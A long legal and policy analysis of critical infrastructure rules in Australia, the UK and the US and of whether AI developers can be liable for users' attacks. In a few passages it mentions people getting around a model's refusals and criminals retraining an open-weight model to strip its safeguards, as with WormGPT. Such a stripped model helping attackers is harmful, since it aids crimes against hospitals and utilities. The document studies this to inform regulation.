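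The company must report an incident within 12 hours of discovering it if the incident is significantly disrupting its service, and within 72 hours if it is less serious. The Act defines a cyber incident by unauthorised access or interference, which fits an outside attacker using AI. The definition fits less well if the company's own AI agent, with full permission to control the pumps, shuts them down by mistake. The company might not have to report that shutdown, even though other water companies may be running the same agent.

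Officials can demand documents, inspect premises and seek civil penalties. Since 2024 they have also been able to order a company to correct a seriously deficient risk programme. Operators of the most important systems can face further duties, such as running cyber exercises or giving ASD technical data from their networks.

If an attack overwhelms the company, the minister can authorise officials to demand information or order the company to act. As a last resort, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) can work on the company's systems itself. Before authorising any of these steps, the minister must conclude that the incident seriously threatens the country's stability, defence or security, and that no other regulatory system offers a practical and effective response. For ASD to intervene, the company must also be unwilling or unable to respond properly, and the prime minister and defence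 minister must agree. These conditions protect companies from hasty interference, but they take time to satisfy, so the powers are better suited to limiting the damage from an automated attack than to stopping it.

### When does the SOCI Act cover AI infrastructure?

The Act has no category for AI. An Australian data centre can qualify as a "data storage or processing asset" if it serves a government body, or if it handles business-critical data for the operator of another critical asset. The centre's owner must know that it is used this way, and the centre must be used wholly or primarily to provide such a service. A data centre that runs an AI model on the records of several large hospitals would probably qualify.

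A general-purpose chatbot with millions of other customers is harder to fit into the definition. The Act also excludes assets outside Australia, so a foreign data centre is not critical infrastructure under the Act, even if Australian hospitals rely on a model running there. The hospitals must still manage the risk of depending on that supplier, but the supplier does not take on the hospitals' duties.

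Even an AI company that runs a qualifying data centre would only have to keep its own service secure and available. The Act would not require it to stop a customer from using its model to attack someone else.

### Australia's 2026 consultation on ministerial directions

In 2026 the Australian government consulted on changes to a separate set of powers in Part 3 of the Act. Section 32 lets the minister order an operator to do or stop doing something to prevent a risk to security. At the time of the consultation, the minister first needed a formal adverse security assessment from ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, and had to be satisfied that existing regulation could not solve the problem.

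*AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), a submission from Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns on AI safety, supports relaxing both conditions. Under the proposal, the minister would only have to obtain and consider advice, and the requirement to rule out other regulation would be less strict. Good Ancestors argues that a compromised AI model used in several sectors could cause "cascading harm within hours". That is a reasonable argument for speed, but a formal assessment is also a check on a minister who might act on weak evidence.

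A second proposal would let the minister restrict high-risk vendors, products or services across a whole sector or type of asset. This suits AI better than orders to individual companies, because energy, water and transport companies may all use the same model. The minister could, for example, order every electricity company to stop using a model whose developer is subject to a hostile government's laws.

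To use that power, the minister would need to know which models were dangerous. Good Ancestors points out that buyers can check control equipment against published specifications, but AI models have no standard tests or certificates to show they are fit for a power station. It wants frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and test results. It also proposes a national system for reporting AI failures, security incidents and near misses, which could begin as a voluntary scheme in an existing agency.

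Until the law requires developers to disclose this information, the charity wants operators to demand it when they buy AI. It says that a model is "almost certainly" an unacceptable risk in critical infrastructure if it has no detailed system card for outside evaluators, meaning a developer's report on the model's capabilities and tests. A large electricity company might persuade a developer to provide one, but a regional water company probably could not and would have to buy a different product.

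The charity also cites its own *AI Legislation Stress Test*, in which 78% to 93% of experts rated the government's current measures against AI threats as inadequate. Only 64 experts contributed, and people who agree to help an AI safety charity may be more worried than most. But the argument about missing information does not depend on the survey, since a minister can hardly ban a dangerous product without a way to identify it.

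### The UK's rules and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 are narrower than Australia's SOCI Act. They concentrate on computer systems, while the Act's risk programme also covers staff, physical intrusion and natural hazards. According to *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, an outline by the law firm Travers Smith, the regulations apply to essential services, cloud providers, online marketplaces and search engines. An operator must report a significant incident within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and the maximum fine is £17 million. Different regulators supervise different sectors.

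The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring more companies under these rules. According to Westminster Brief, a government speaker told the Lords in July 2026 that these would include "large load controllers", which manage significant flows of electricity to or from smart appliances. An attacker who took over such a company could switch many appliances on or off at once without entering a power station. As introduced, the Bill would also require an initial warning within 24 hours and a full report within 72, and raise the maximum fine to 4% of worldwide turnover if that is more than £17 million.

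The government introduced the Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The Commons passed it, and by late October 2026 it had reached the last stage in the Lords at which peers could make substantial changes. Many of the details will depend on regulations that ministers make afterwards.

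MPs had discussed near misses before the AI minister raised them in October. In February 2026 the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports state whether an autonomous or adaptive AI system had failed in a way new to that sector, even if the operator had prevented any harm. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records the debate.

On 12 October the government said it would consider how operators could identify and report near misses, and how to investigate AI incidents so that others could learn from them. Narayan also announced work on a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office warned that an incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread further than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. None of these statements immediately gave operators a new duty.

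Requiring operators to report near misses could be useful because a hospital that blocks a new kind of attack knows something that other hospitals need to know. But automated tools can make thousands of failed attempts, and a regulator could not read a report on each. Spencer's amendment deals with this by covering only new kinds of failure. The amendment would be less useful against human attackers who use AI, because their victims often cannot tell that AI was involved. A rule that applied to new techniques, whether or not AI was known to be involved, would cover more of those cases.

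According to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026), ministers have also broadened the reporting test, so companies must consider more types of data when deciding whether to report.

### Whom could the October AI clause reach?

The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October. Smith reads it as a power to inspect and penalise AI companies anywhere in the world. Telecompaper describes something narrower, and if that account is right, the amendment would mainly be used in investigations after an incident.

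On Smith's reading, the government would reach a developer through its customers. The Bill lets a regulator designate a company as a "critical supplier" if an incident at that company could disrupt an essential service and have a significant effect on the economy or society. An American developer whose model helped to balance Britain's electricity grid might meet that test, and being abroad would not by itself exempt it.

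But the original Bill covered only companies that supply an operator directly. In UK Parliament's *Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed extending the Bill to goods and services supplied through intermediaries if an operator "materially depends" on them. Without such a change, regulators would struggle to designate a developer whose model reached an energy company inside another firm's software. Smith says the clause could also cover the developer of an open-weight model, but that is harder to reconcile with the original test because an energy company can download such a model without a contract with its developer.

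A bigger limit is that designation covers only developers that supply operators of essential services, and an attacker may use a model that no British hospital or power company has bought. The power would therefore work better against flaws in the AI that operators use than against models that help people attack them. The most popular model among criminals could remain outside the law altogether, though a developer that supplied both operators and attackers might have to improve its safeguards.

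British officials would also find it difficult to inspect an unwilling company in California or China, but they would have more influence over its British customers. In August the government proposed a power to order essential services to stop using technology from companies it considers a national security risk, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026). The threat of losing those customers could persuade a foreign developer to co-operate, unless Britain needed the model more than the developer needed British business.

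This is Smith's main worry. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The British figure shows that delays happen, but it is weak evidence about this clause, because Britain had no law on frontier developers at the time. Smith's complaint about procedure is stronger. The government introduced the clause so late that Parliament was likely to have only one day, 26 October, to examine it properly.

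### Could ministers switch off an AI system?

The Bill gives ministers power to direct regulated companies when national security is at risk. The government tabled changes to this part in August (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). Some parliamentarians want a power specific to AI. The MP Alex Sobel drafted one for emergencies in which an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks. His amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), covers both autonomous and non-autonomous systems, so it would apply whether or not a person had directed the attack. The Commons had not considered the amendment when that text appeared.

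By September peers were calling for an "AI kill switch", and ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse. Such a power could work well against a system running in a British data centre, but it would be much weaker against one running abroad and useless against copies of an open-weight model on attackers' own computers.

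Switching a model off could also harm the people the order was meant to protect, for example by disrupting hospitals that used the same model to read scans. British firms would also need to reduce their reliance on foreign technology, as the headline of Kelly (2026), *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, suggests. MPs rejected an amendment on reliance on foreign technologies by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

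### The United States: strict for electricity, weak for water

US federal law has no equivalent of the SOCI Act, which applies the same basic duties across many sectors. The rules depend on the industry, and they differ greatly between two services that the public needs every day.

Owners and operators of the main electricity grid must follow cybersecurity standards written by NERC, an industry body, and approved by the federal energy regulator. The standards cover access to control systems, staff training, suppliers and recovery plans, and penalties for violations can exceed $1 million a day. The standards generally do not apply to the local lines that deliver power to homes. If the President declares a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can order companies to take protective measures.

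Water companies have far weaker duties. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and prepare an emergency plan. They must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency every five years that they have done so, but the law sets no detailed security standard. In 2023 the agency told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the policy in court, and the agency withdrew it. In 2024 the agency reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating the basic requirements of the 2018 law.

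A company might have to meet strict standards for a large power station but very few for the pumps that supply the same town with water. An attacker with an automated tool can look for weaknesses in both.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) was meant to make reporting more consistent. It requires companies to report significant incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has put a final rule into effect. CISA missed its original deadline of October 2025 for that rule. Its 2024 draft would have covered about 316,000 organisations. CIRCIA would give the government a better picture of attacks across the country, but it does not require anyone to improve their defences.

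The executive order and CISA directive of June 2026 do not change this division. An executive order mainly instructs federal agencies, and CISA's binding directives apply to federal civilian agencies. Neither would normally give a private water company a new security duty.

Senator Mark Warner has proposed a bill to update the government's plans for all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. These plans set priorities and help agencies work with companies. A better plan for water could set out how AI changes the risks and which defences to buy first. But a sector plan is not binding, so a water company would not be fined for ignoring it.

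### Attacks that are faster than the reporting deadline

Shortening the deadline can help to warn other operators, and some countries already have very short ones.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report of a serious incident |
|---|---|
| US electricity standards | 1 hour after the company decides that an incident is reportable |
| Singapore, critical information infrastructure | 2 hours after the owner becomes aware |
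| India, national incident reporting rules | 6 hours after noticing or learning of the incident |
| Australia, SOCI Act | 12 hours after the operator becomes aware |
| UK Bill | 24 hours, with a full report within 72 |
| UK, 2018 regulations | 72 hours after the operator becomes aware |
| US, CIRCIA | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred |

Every deadline starts only after someone has noticed the attack or recognised how serious it is. If intruders enter a water company's network in March and its staff find them in June, a two-hour deadline helps very little. For fast attacks, it matters more that operators detect intruders automatically, keep office computers separate from control systems and can run the plant by hand.

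The SOCI Act comes closest to requiring such measures across many sectors, since its risk programmes must limit the harm from an attack as well as try to prevent it. The American electricity standards are more specific about control systems. The British regulations also require operators to limit the effects of incidents, but they cover only larger operators. CIRCIA addresses speed only by requiring reports.

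Very short deadlines can also take people away from stopping an attack, because in the first hour the people who would write the report are often the ones responding. A brief automatic alert with technical details would take less of the victim's time than a long form and be more useful to other companies.

### Many operators and one shared supplier

An attacker who breaks into an IT contractor may be able to enter the networks of all its customers. The UK Bill deals with this risk more directly than the 2018 regulations because it gives large and medium managed service providers duties of their own. In the Lords debate, the government speaker said these providers are an increasingly attractive way in for attackers because they have deep access to customers' systems.

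One amendment would have gone further by capping how many customers a provider could serve in any one sector. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) calls this limit the "critical risk threshold". A cap would reduce the damage from a single breach, but it might force hospitals to leave a good provider for a worse one. It would be particularly hard to apply to AI, where a few developers make the strongest models and many software companies build on them.

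Designating critical suppliers is more flexible. A pathology laboratory that serves several large hospitals would be an obvious candidate, because an attack on it can disrupt care at all of them, as happened in south-east London in 2024. But the original Bill left most of designated suppliers' duties to later regulations, and regulators must first identify the important suppliers. An operator knows its own contractors but may not know which AI models they use.

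Australia's Act makes each operator manage the risks from its own suppliers. This works for individual companies but can miss a risk they share. If fifty hospitals each reasonably chose the same AI product, one flaw could disrupt all fifty, and no hospital would be responsible for that shared risk. The proposed vendor restrictions would let the minister address it, but only if someone had noticed it. Singapore amended its Cybersecurity Act in 2024 to cover major cloud and data centre providers. The amendments also require essential services that rely on a vendor's critical computer system to obtain binding security commitments from the vendor.

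US electricity standards require companies to consider cyber risks when buying important equipment and software. These rules bind the buyer, and most other sectors have no equivalent. If one AI supplier served electricity, water and hospitals, no single federal regulator would have clear authority over the risk to all three.

### Small operators that cannot afford to comply

Governments usually exempt small operators to spare them the cost of compliance, but this leaves their customers with less protection. Australia's general definition leaves out water systems with fewer than 100,000 connections, and the British regulations normally cover drinking water suppliers only if they serve at least 200,000 people. The Bill also leaves out small managed service providers unless a regulator designates them.

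Exempting small operators made more sense when an attacker had to work for days on each target and would usually prefer a large one. Automated tools let an attacker try thousands of small targets with little effort. An attack on a town's water supply would affect fewer people than one on London's, but the town might have one IT employee and no other source of water.

Lowering the thresholds alone would not solve this. A small water company cannot employ security staff around the clock, and a fine would leave it with less money for repairs. The Bill would also let regulators recover more of their costs from the companies they supervise, which could add to the burden. A few cheap requirements, such as changing default passwords and removing control systems from the open internet, would be easier to justify and would probably stop many of the attacks seen so far, since most have exploited ordinary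 weaknesses.

Governments can also provide the defences themselves. In two British pilots, AI helped find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 code repositories in 18 government departments, according to Narayan. Ministers have extended the programme across government. Small water companies often use the same commercial products, so testing those products centrally could protect many companies at little cost to each. But the pilots covered government code, and finding flaws in a supplier's product would not ensure that every small customer installed the fix.

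For now the British government prefers voluntary measures. Martin reported that the government's December 2026 action plan contains no new legal obligations apart from a ban on ransom payments by the public sector and some critical infrastructure operators. The ban may make those operators less attractive to criminals, but it will not help an operator that cannot restore its files. It therefore makes good backups more important, especially for operators with little money to spend on them.

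### Should AI itself be critical infrastructure?

Some of the equipment behind AI already counts as critical infrastructure. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which brought them more government support but no new legal duties. The Bill would add duties, but only for data centres above certain sizes. The United States does not list AI among its 16 critical sectors, but it does list information technology, which includes many of the companies that provide AI.

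The case for designating AI as critical infrastructure is that if hospitals, electricity companies and transport operators all need the same model, its failure could disrupt all of them at once. Designation could require the developer to protect the model from tampering, keep a backup service running and warn customers about incidents. It would also give the government a reason to plan for the loss of a model before people's lives depended on it.

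However, the word "AI" is too broad for this purpose, because it covers both a program that sorts a hospital's spam and a frontier model that controls an electricity network. Governments would do better to designate particular services that many essential operators cannot quickly replace, as they do with other suppliers. They could then leave out most AI products without having to define AI.

Designation would do much less about people who use AI to attack. Infrastructure law mainly protects the public from service failures, but a model can help an attacker without failing. A duty to keep the model available could make it harder to withdraw after criminals began to misuse it. The law would have to specify whether keeping the service running for hospitals took priority over cutting off attackers, and might need to require the developer to keep a restricted version running for essential users.

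The amendments that MLex described in August include a proposal to address misuse directly by requiring regulated AI services to prove that they could neither conduct nor support attacks on critical infrastructure. No developer of a general-purpose model could prove that, because an engineer who repairs a network and a criminal who breaks into it need much of the same information. A duty to test for dangerous abilities and reduce the risk would be more realistic. It would also go well beyond traditional infrastructure law, because it would make the developer responsible for what its users do to other people's systems.

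## Can the developer be held liable for a user's attack?

A developer is usually not liable if it offered a general-purpose model and did not mean to help the attacker. In Britain, Australia and the United States, most of the relevant crimes require the developer to intend the attack, or at least to believe that it will happen. A victim suing for negligence does not have to prove intent or belief, but must show that the developer should be held responsible for someone else's deliberate crime and that the model made a difference to the attack. The developers most at risk of liability are those that build models for criminals and those that learn a particular user is an attacker and keep serving that user.

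Suppose the man who held a hospital's files to ransom used an agent built on a popular general-purpose model. The developer prohibits hacking and trained the model to refuse to help with it, but the man got around the safeguards. Nobody at the company had heard of him or the hospital.

### Helping someone else commit a crime

English prosecutors can charge a person who intentionally helps with a crime as if he had committed it himself. *Secondary Liability*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guide, explains that the helper must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know the existing facts that make it criminal. Since the Supreme Court decided *R v Jogee* (2016), foreseeing that someone might commit a crime is only evidence of an intention to help. The developer may well foresee that some users will attack hospitals, but it does not intend to help them.

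A helper can be guilty without knowing exactly which crime will follow. Someone who supplies a gun to a man with no lawful use for it, intending to equip him for one of several crimes, can be guilty of whichever of them he commits. A general-purpose model is different because nearly all its users have lawful purposes.

The developer would face a much greater risk of liability if its staff read the man's instructions, realised that he was attacking a hospital and let the agent continue, because a jury could infer that they intended to help him. To convict the company, prosecutors would then have to attribute the employees' intention to it. English courts traditionally treated only the intentions of the few people who controlled a company as the company's own. A 2023 Act made companies liable for economic crimes committed by senior managers, and the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025,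 proposed extending that rule to every offence. An engineer who ignored an alert might not be senior enough under either rule. Australia's Criminal Code is more flexible because prosecutors can prove a company's intention by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence.

Under US federal law, someone who helps with a crime is generally liable only if they wanted it to succeed. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, contrasts two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a website that carried prostitution adverts, edited the adverts to disguise what was being sold and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and three more were convicted at trial. FedEx, according to its indictment, kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings. But it gave them the same service as its other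 customers, and the Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. The department gave no reason, so the outcome sets no precedent, though the judge had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove intent.

The developer resembles FedEx in offering everyone the same service, but the help is more like Backpage's because the model may write code for a particular hospital's network. An employee who knowingly wrote that code would clearly be an accomplice, but the company's managers do not know what the model writes. Just Security therefore expects prosecutors to look for deliberate choices by the company, such as configuring a model to get around safety filters or seeking out criminal customers.

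Prosecutors in Florida are testing whether an AI developer can be criminally liable under existing law for a user's attack. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Uthmeier alleges that the accused gunman asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when more people would be on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors had subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats to harm others, and that OpenAI denied responsibility.

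*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, cites a state rule that can treat anyone who aids or counsels a crime as a principal offender. Uthmeier said that ChatGPT would face murder charges "if ChatGPT were a person". But Florida courts require a principal to have a conscious intent that the crime take place, so prosecutors would have to find that intent among people at OpenAI. The company's policies may show what its staff knew about dangerous conversations in general, but that knowledge is not the same as intending the crime.

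### The UK offences of encouraging or assisting crime

A developer faces a greater risk of liability under the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its offences apply even if the attack never happens, and two of them do not require an intention to help.

- Section 44 covers an act capable of encouraging or assisting an offence, if the person intends to encourage or assist it. Foreseeable help is not enough.
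- Section 45 applies if the person believes that the offence will be committed and that the act will encourage or assist it.
- Section 46 applies if the person believes that one or more of several offences will be committed, without knowing which, and that the act will encourage or assist at least one of them.

In *R v Sadique* (2013) the Court of Appeal upheld the use of a single section 46 charge against a man accused of supplying chemicals believing they would help others deal in class A and class B drugs, and the charge did not require him to know which class.

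A prosecutor could make the same argument against an AI developer. If the company has a hundred million users, its managers may be practically certain that some of them will commit computer offences with the model's help. Anthropic has published its own analysis of such misuse, so it could hardly deny knowing that it was possible. Read literally, sections 45 and 46 might cover a belief of this kind. But the same reading might also cover a phone company or a laptop manufacturer, so there is good reason to expect courts to require a more specific belief. English courts do not appear to have decided the point for AI.

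Even on a literal reading, the developer would have a defence if it proved that it had acted reasonably. In deciding this, a court must consider the seriousness of the expected offence and the purpose for which the defendant claims to have acted. A developer that provided a useful service to millions of people and made serious efforts to stop misuse would probably have acted reasonably. A developer that kept serving a known attacker would not have, unless perhaps the police had asked it to keep his account open while they traced him.

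This defence gives developers a reason to monitor users and act on what they find. Without it, a company could be less exposed to liability if it never read its alerts, because it would then form no belief about any particular attack.

A foreign developer can commit these offences if it knows or believes that the attack might take place at least partly in England or Wales. The maximum penalty is normally the same as for the attack itself, though a company can only be fined. The offences are notoriously complicated, but in 2011 the Court of Appeal rejected an argument that section 46 was too vague to be compatible with human rights law, according to LCCSA's *R v (1) OMAR SADIQUE (2) ZAKIR HUSSAIN (2011)*. UK Parliament's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* records a committee chairman's complaint that the government had described legal commentators' "trenchant criticism" as mere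 "interest".

If the woman planning a biological attack got instructions for making a weapon from a model, a prosecutor might also argue that the model's developer had committed the British offence of providing instruction in biological weapons (section 54 of the Terrorism Act 2000). The developer would have a strong defence, because it can show that it ran the service wholly for purposes other than terrorism.

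### Supplying tools for computer crime

Governments also punish people who supply hacking tools, whether or not anyone uses them. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention requires its members to criminalise intentionally making or supplying a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer offences.

The drafters chose the word "primarily" as a compromise. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, they considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but thought this would make the offence almost impossible to prove. They also rejected the option of covering every tool and making liability depend only on the supplier's intention. The test they chose will usually exclude dual-use tools, which have both lawful and criminal uses. The supplier must also directly intend the tool to be used for an offence, and tools made for authorised security testing are exempt.

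*Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes* (Fiorinelli and Zucca, 2025) applies this test to generative AI and concludes that a provider would be liable only if it acted intentionally and had developed the system primarily for crime.

Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 goes further, because it does not require the tool to have a primarily criminal purpose. A supplier is guilty if he intends someone to use the tool for computer misuse, or if he supplies it "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way. The offence covers any program or electronic data, so it could apply to a model's parameters as well as to attack code.

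Security researchers objected that this could criminalise their ordinary tools. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reported that the government issued guidelines in response to their lobbying. The Act does not define "likely", but the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* tells prosecutors that they must prove belief and that suspicion is not enough. They should consider whether the supplier developed the tool solely for crime, whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes and whether legitimate sellers offer it. They should also consider who received it, since sending a tool to vetted security professionals is different from posting it openly.

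Australia has a narrower offence. Section 478.4 of the Criminal Code, reproduced in Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Data with Intent to Commit Computer Offence*, requires the supplier to intend that someone use the data to commit or facilitate one of the more serious computer offences. Believing that misuse is likely is not enough. The maximum sentence is three years, compared with two in Britain.

| What the company or person supplies | UK, section 3A | Australia, section 478.4 |
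|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model with safeguards | Probably no offence, because its main uses are lawful | No offence without an intention that someone misuse it |
| A model built and sold for hacking | Offence | Offence |
| An open-weight model published for general use | Probably no offence, but "likely" leaves some doubt | No offence without an intention that someone misuse it |
| An altered open-weight model, advertised to criminals | Offence by the person who altered and supplied it | Offence by the same person |

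Someone who sells a model for use in crime may also face more serious charges. Adam Mudd, a British teenager, wrote a program that overwhelms websites with traffic, used it himself and sold it to others. Attackers used it about 1.7 million times. He admitted unauthorised access to computers and impairing their operation, and the Court of Appeal reduced his sentence to 21 months.

ARTEX, the attack framework that began as a tool for testing defences, is a harder case. Publishing it in July would not necessarily have been an offence under section 3A. But anyone who knew about the attacks and still supplied it openly in November would find it harder to deny believing that someone was likely to misuse it.

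### Open-weight models that others alter

The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the parameters can remove the refusals by training it further. In 2023 a seller on criminal forums offered a chatbot called WormGPT, reportedly built on GPT-J, an open model that a research group had published two years earlier. The seller had designed WormGPT for crime, but publishing a model for general use did not make the research group responsible for his purpose.

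Section 3A's phrase "likely to be used" is harder to apply to something that many people copy. If a million people download a model and one in ten thousand uses it for hacking, a hundred people will misuse it, but the chance that any particular copy is misused is only 0.01%. A prosecutor might rely on the number of people who misuse the model, and the developer on the low risk from each copy. Crown Prosecution Service guidance favours the developer because it emphasises ordinary use, but it does not bind a court.

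Knowledge gained after publication also has less effect on an open-weight developer's liability. A company that runs a model on its own computers provides an ongoing service, so continuing to serve an attacker after a warning can amount to new help. An open-weight developer that learns about an attacker only after he has downloaded the model may have given him no further help. It therefore faces less risk of criminal liability for a particular user's attack, although it also has less power to stop him.

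### Deaths caused by recklessness or gross negligence

If an attack kills someone, prosecutors may not need to prove that the developer intended to help the attacker. They could argue that the developer itself committed a crime by releasing a dangerous product.

American prosecutors have considered criminal charges against companies over deaths involving other products. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fire, alleging that executives had known about a defect and put costs ahead of safety. The jury acquitted Ford. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver but found no basis for charging the company.

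Just Security contrasts these cases with *People v Knoller*, in which a California jury convicted a woman whose dogs killed a neighbour. There had been about 30 earlier incidents, and people had told her to muzzle the dogs. An equivalent AI case might involve a developer that received repeated, credible warnings about a specific and imminent attack and chose not to use an available, widely accepted safeguard. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because a human attacker, unlike a dog, makes a free and informed decision to commit a crime.

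In Britain, a company commits corporate manslaughter if the way it manages its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care. Senior managers must have played a substantial part in the breach. The fine is unlimited. The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone intended harm, but it must prove that the company owed the victim a duty of care, which is also the main obstacle in a civil claim.

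### Can the victims sue?

A hospital or patient suing for negligence must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused their loss. Foreseeability would be the easiest part to prove, since developers predict in published reports that people will misuse their models. Foreseeability is not enough by itself, because English law does not generally make one person responsible for preventing another's deliberate wrongdoing. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), the House of Lords held that the owner of an empty cinema was not liable when vandals started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings.

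A court may make an exception where the defendant had control over the wrongdoer. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), the House of Lords accepted that officers supervising young offenders could owe a duty to the owners of yachts that the offenders damaged while escaping. A company that runs a model on its own computers can close users' accounts, but this gives it much less control than a guard has over a prisoner. A court may also impose a duty on someone who negligently creates a danger that others are likely to set off, such as the person in Lord Goff's example in *Littlewoods* who leaves fireworks in an unlocked shed. A claimant could argue that releasing a model with strong hacking capabilities and weak safeguards is similar. This is probably the best argument available, but the model's many lawful uses weaken the comparison.

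Australian courts are also cautious. In *Modbury Triangle Shopping Centre v Anzil* (2000), the High Court held that a shopping centre owed no duty to protect a man from attackers in its unlit car park.

The victim would then have to prove causation. If the man could have carried out the same attack with another model, an old hacking tool or a search engine, the developer may not have caused the loss. Evidence of uplift therefore matters in court as well as to lawmakers. The NCSC's finding that attackers' AI frameworks offered no new techniques would help a developer's defence. A victim could reply that the man had neither the patience nor the skill to use the existing techniques without the model. His conversations with the model might prove this. The developer would have to disclose any it still had in the lawsuit, but with an open-weight model there may be no record.

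Liability also depends on the type of loss. English negligence law seldom compensates for purely financial loss, and most of the hospital's loss from locked files and cancelled operations would be of that kind. An injured patient has a better claim, but must also show that the delay in treatment caused the injury.

Product liability avoids some of these problems because the victim need not prove carelessness. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer is liable for injury or damage to private property caused by a defective product. The Act does not cover a hospital's business losses. It was written for goods, and software that someone downloads or uses online may not count as goods. The Law Commission began reviewing the Act in 2025. The EU has revised its rules to include software. The revised rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and exempt free and open-source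 software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Even if a model is a product, the victim must show that it was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A model may be defective if it helps anyone who claims to be a security tester, but perhaps not if it helps an attacker only after weeks of ingenious deception.

### What courts have decided so far

As of December 2026, no court appears to have held an AI developer liable for a user's cyber, biological or infrastructure attack. The closest American rulings concern other products. In *Twitter v Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued social media companies for hosting the group's material. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". In 2025 it also rejected Mexico's claim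 that American gunmakers had aided illegal sales to traffickers, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they took part in those sales.

Both claims concerned aiding and abetting, so they do not settle whether a developer could be liable for its own negligence or a defective design. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue negligence and product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any finding of liability. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son had killed her, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. That case involves harm to someone other than the user, but a delusional man's violence may be easier to attribute to a chatbot than a planned attack by someone who knew what he was doing.

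Developers cannot expect to avoid liability by arguing that the model is a separate person. Air Canada made a similar argument after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024. But that case concerned the airline's misleading advice to its own customer and involved no crime by a third party.

American developers may also rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many claims over content that other people provide, but it is unsettled whether the section covers text that a model generates. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let people bring federal product liability claims over AI systems.

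### Damage that no company could pay for

A victim who wins may still not receive full compensation. A single cyberattack, like the one on Jaguar Land Rover, can cost more than many companies are worth, and a pandemic could cost trillions. A developer worth £10 billion has no more to lose from causing £1 trillion of damage than from causing £10 billion, because it would be bankrupt either way. The threat of being sued therefore gives it too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. A small group that publishes an open-weight model may have almost no assets to lose.

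Compulsory insurance could help with medium-sized losses, and an insurer might demand better safeguards before offering cover. But it cannot solve the problem of damage larger than insurers can pay for. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could have led to an uninsurable disaster. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened, and the first major attack might come before any smaller case.

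### Should developers face a new offence?

A new offence could apply to a developer that recklessly released a model capable of helping with a mass-casualty attack. Prosecutors would have to prove that the developer's managers saw a serious risk and took it without good reason, but not that they wanted an attack or expected a particular one. A company that hid its own test results to meet a launch date could be convicted of this offence, but probably not under the existing law on accomplices.

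It is hard to decide when the risk is unreasonable. Every capable model carries some risk of misuse, and experts disagree about how much help models give to would-be biological attackers. A jury that knows an attack happened might think the danger was more obvious than it was. The offence could also discourage developers from testing for dangerous abilities, since the results would be evidence that they knew of the risk. A defence for developers that tested properly and acted on the results would reduce this problem.

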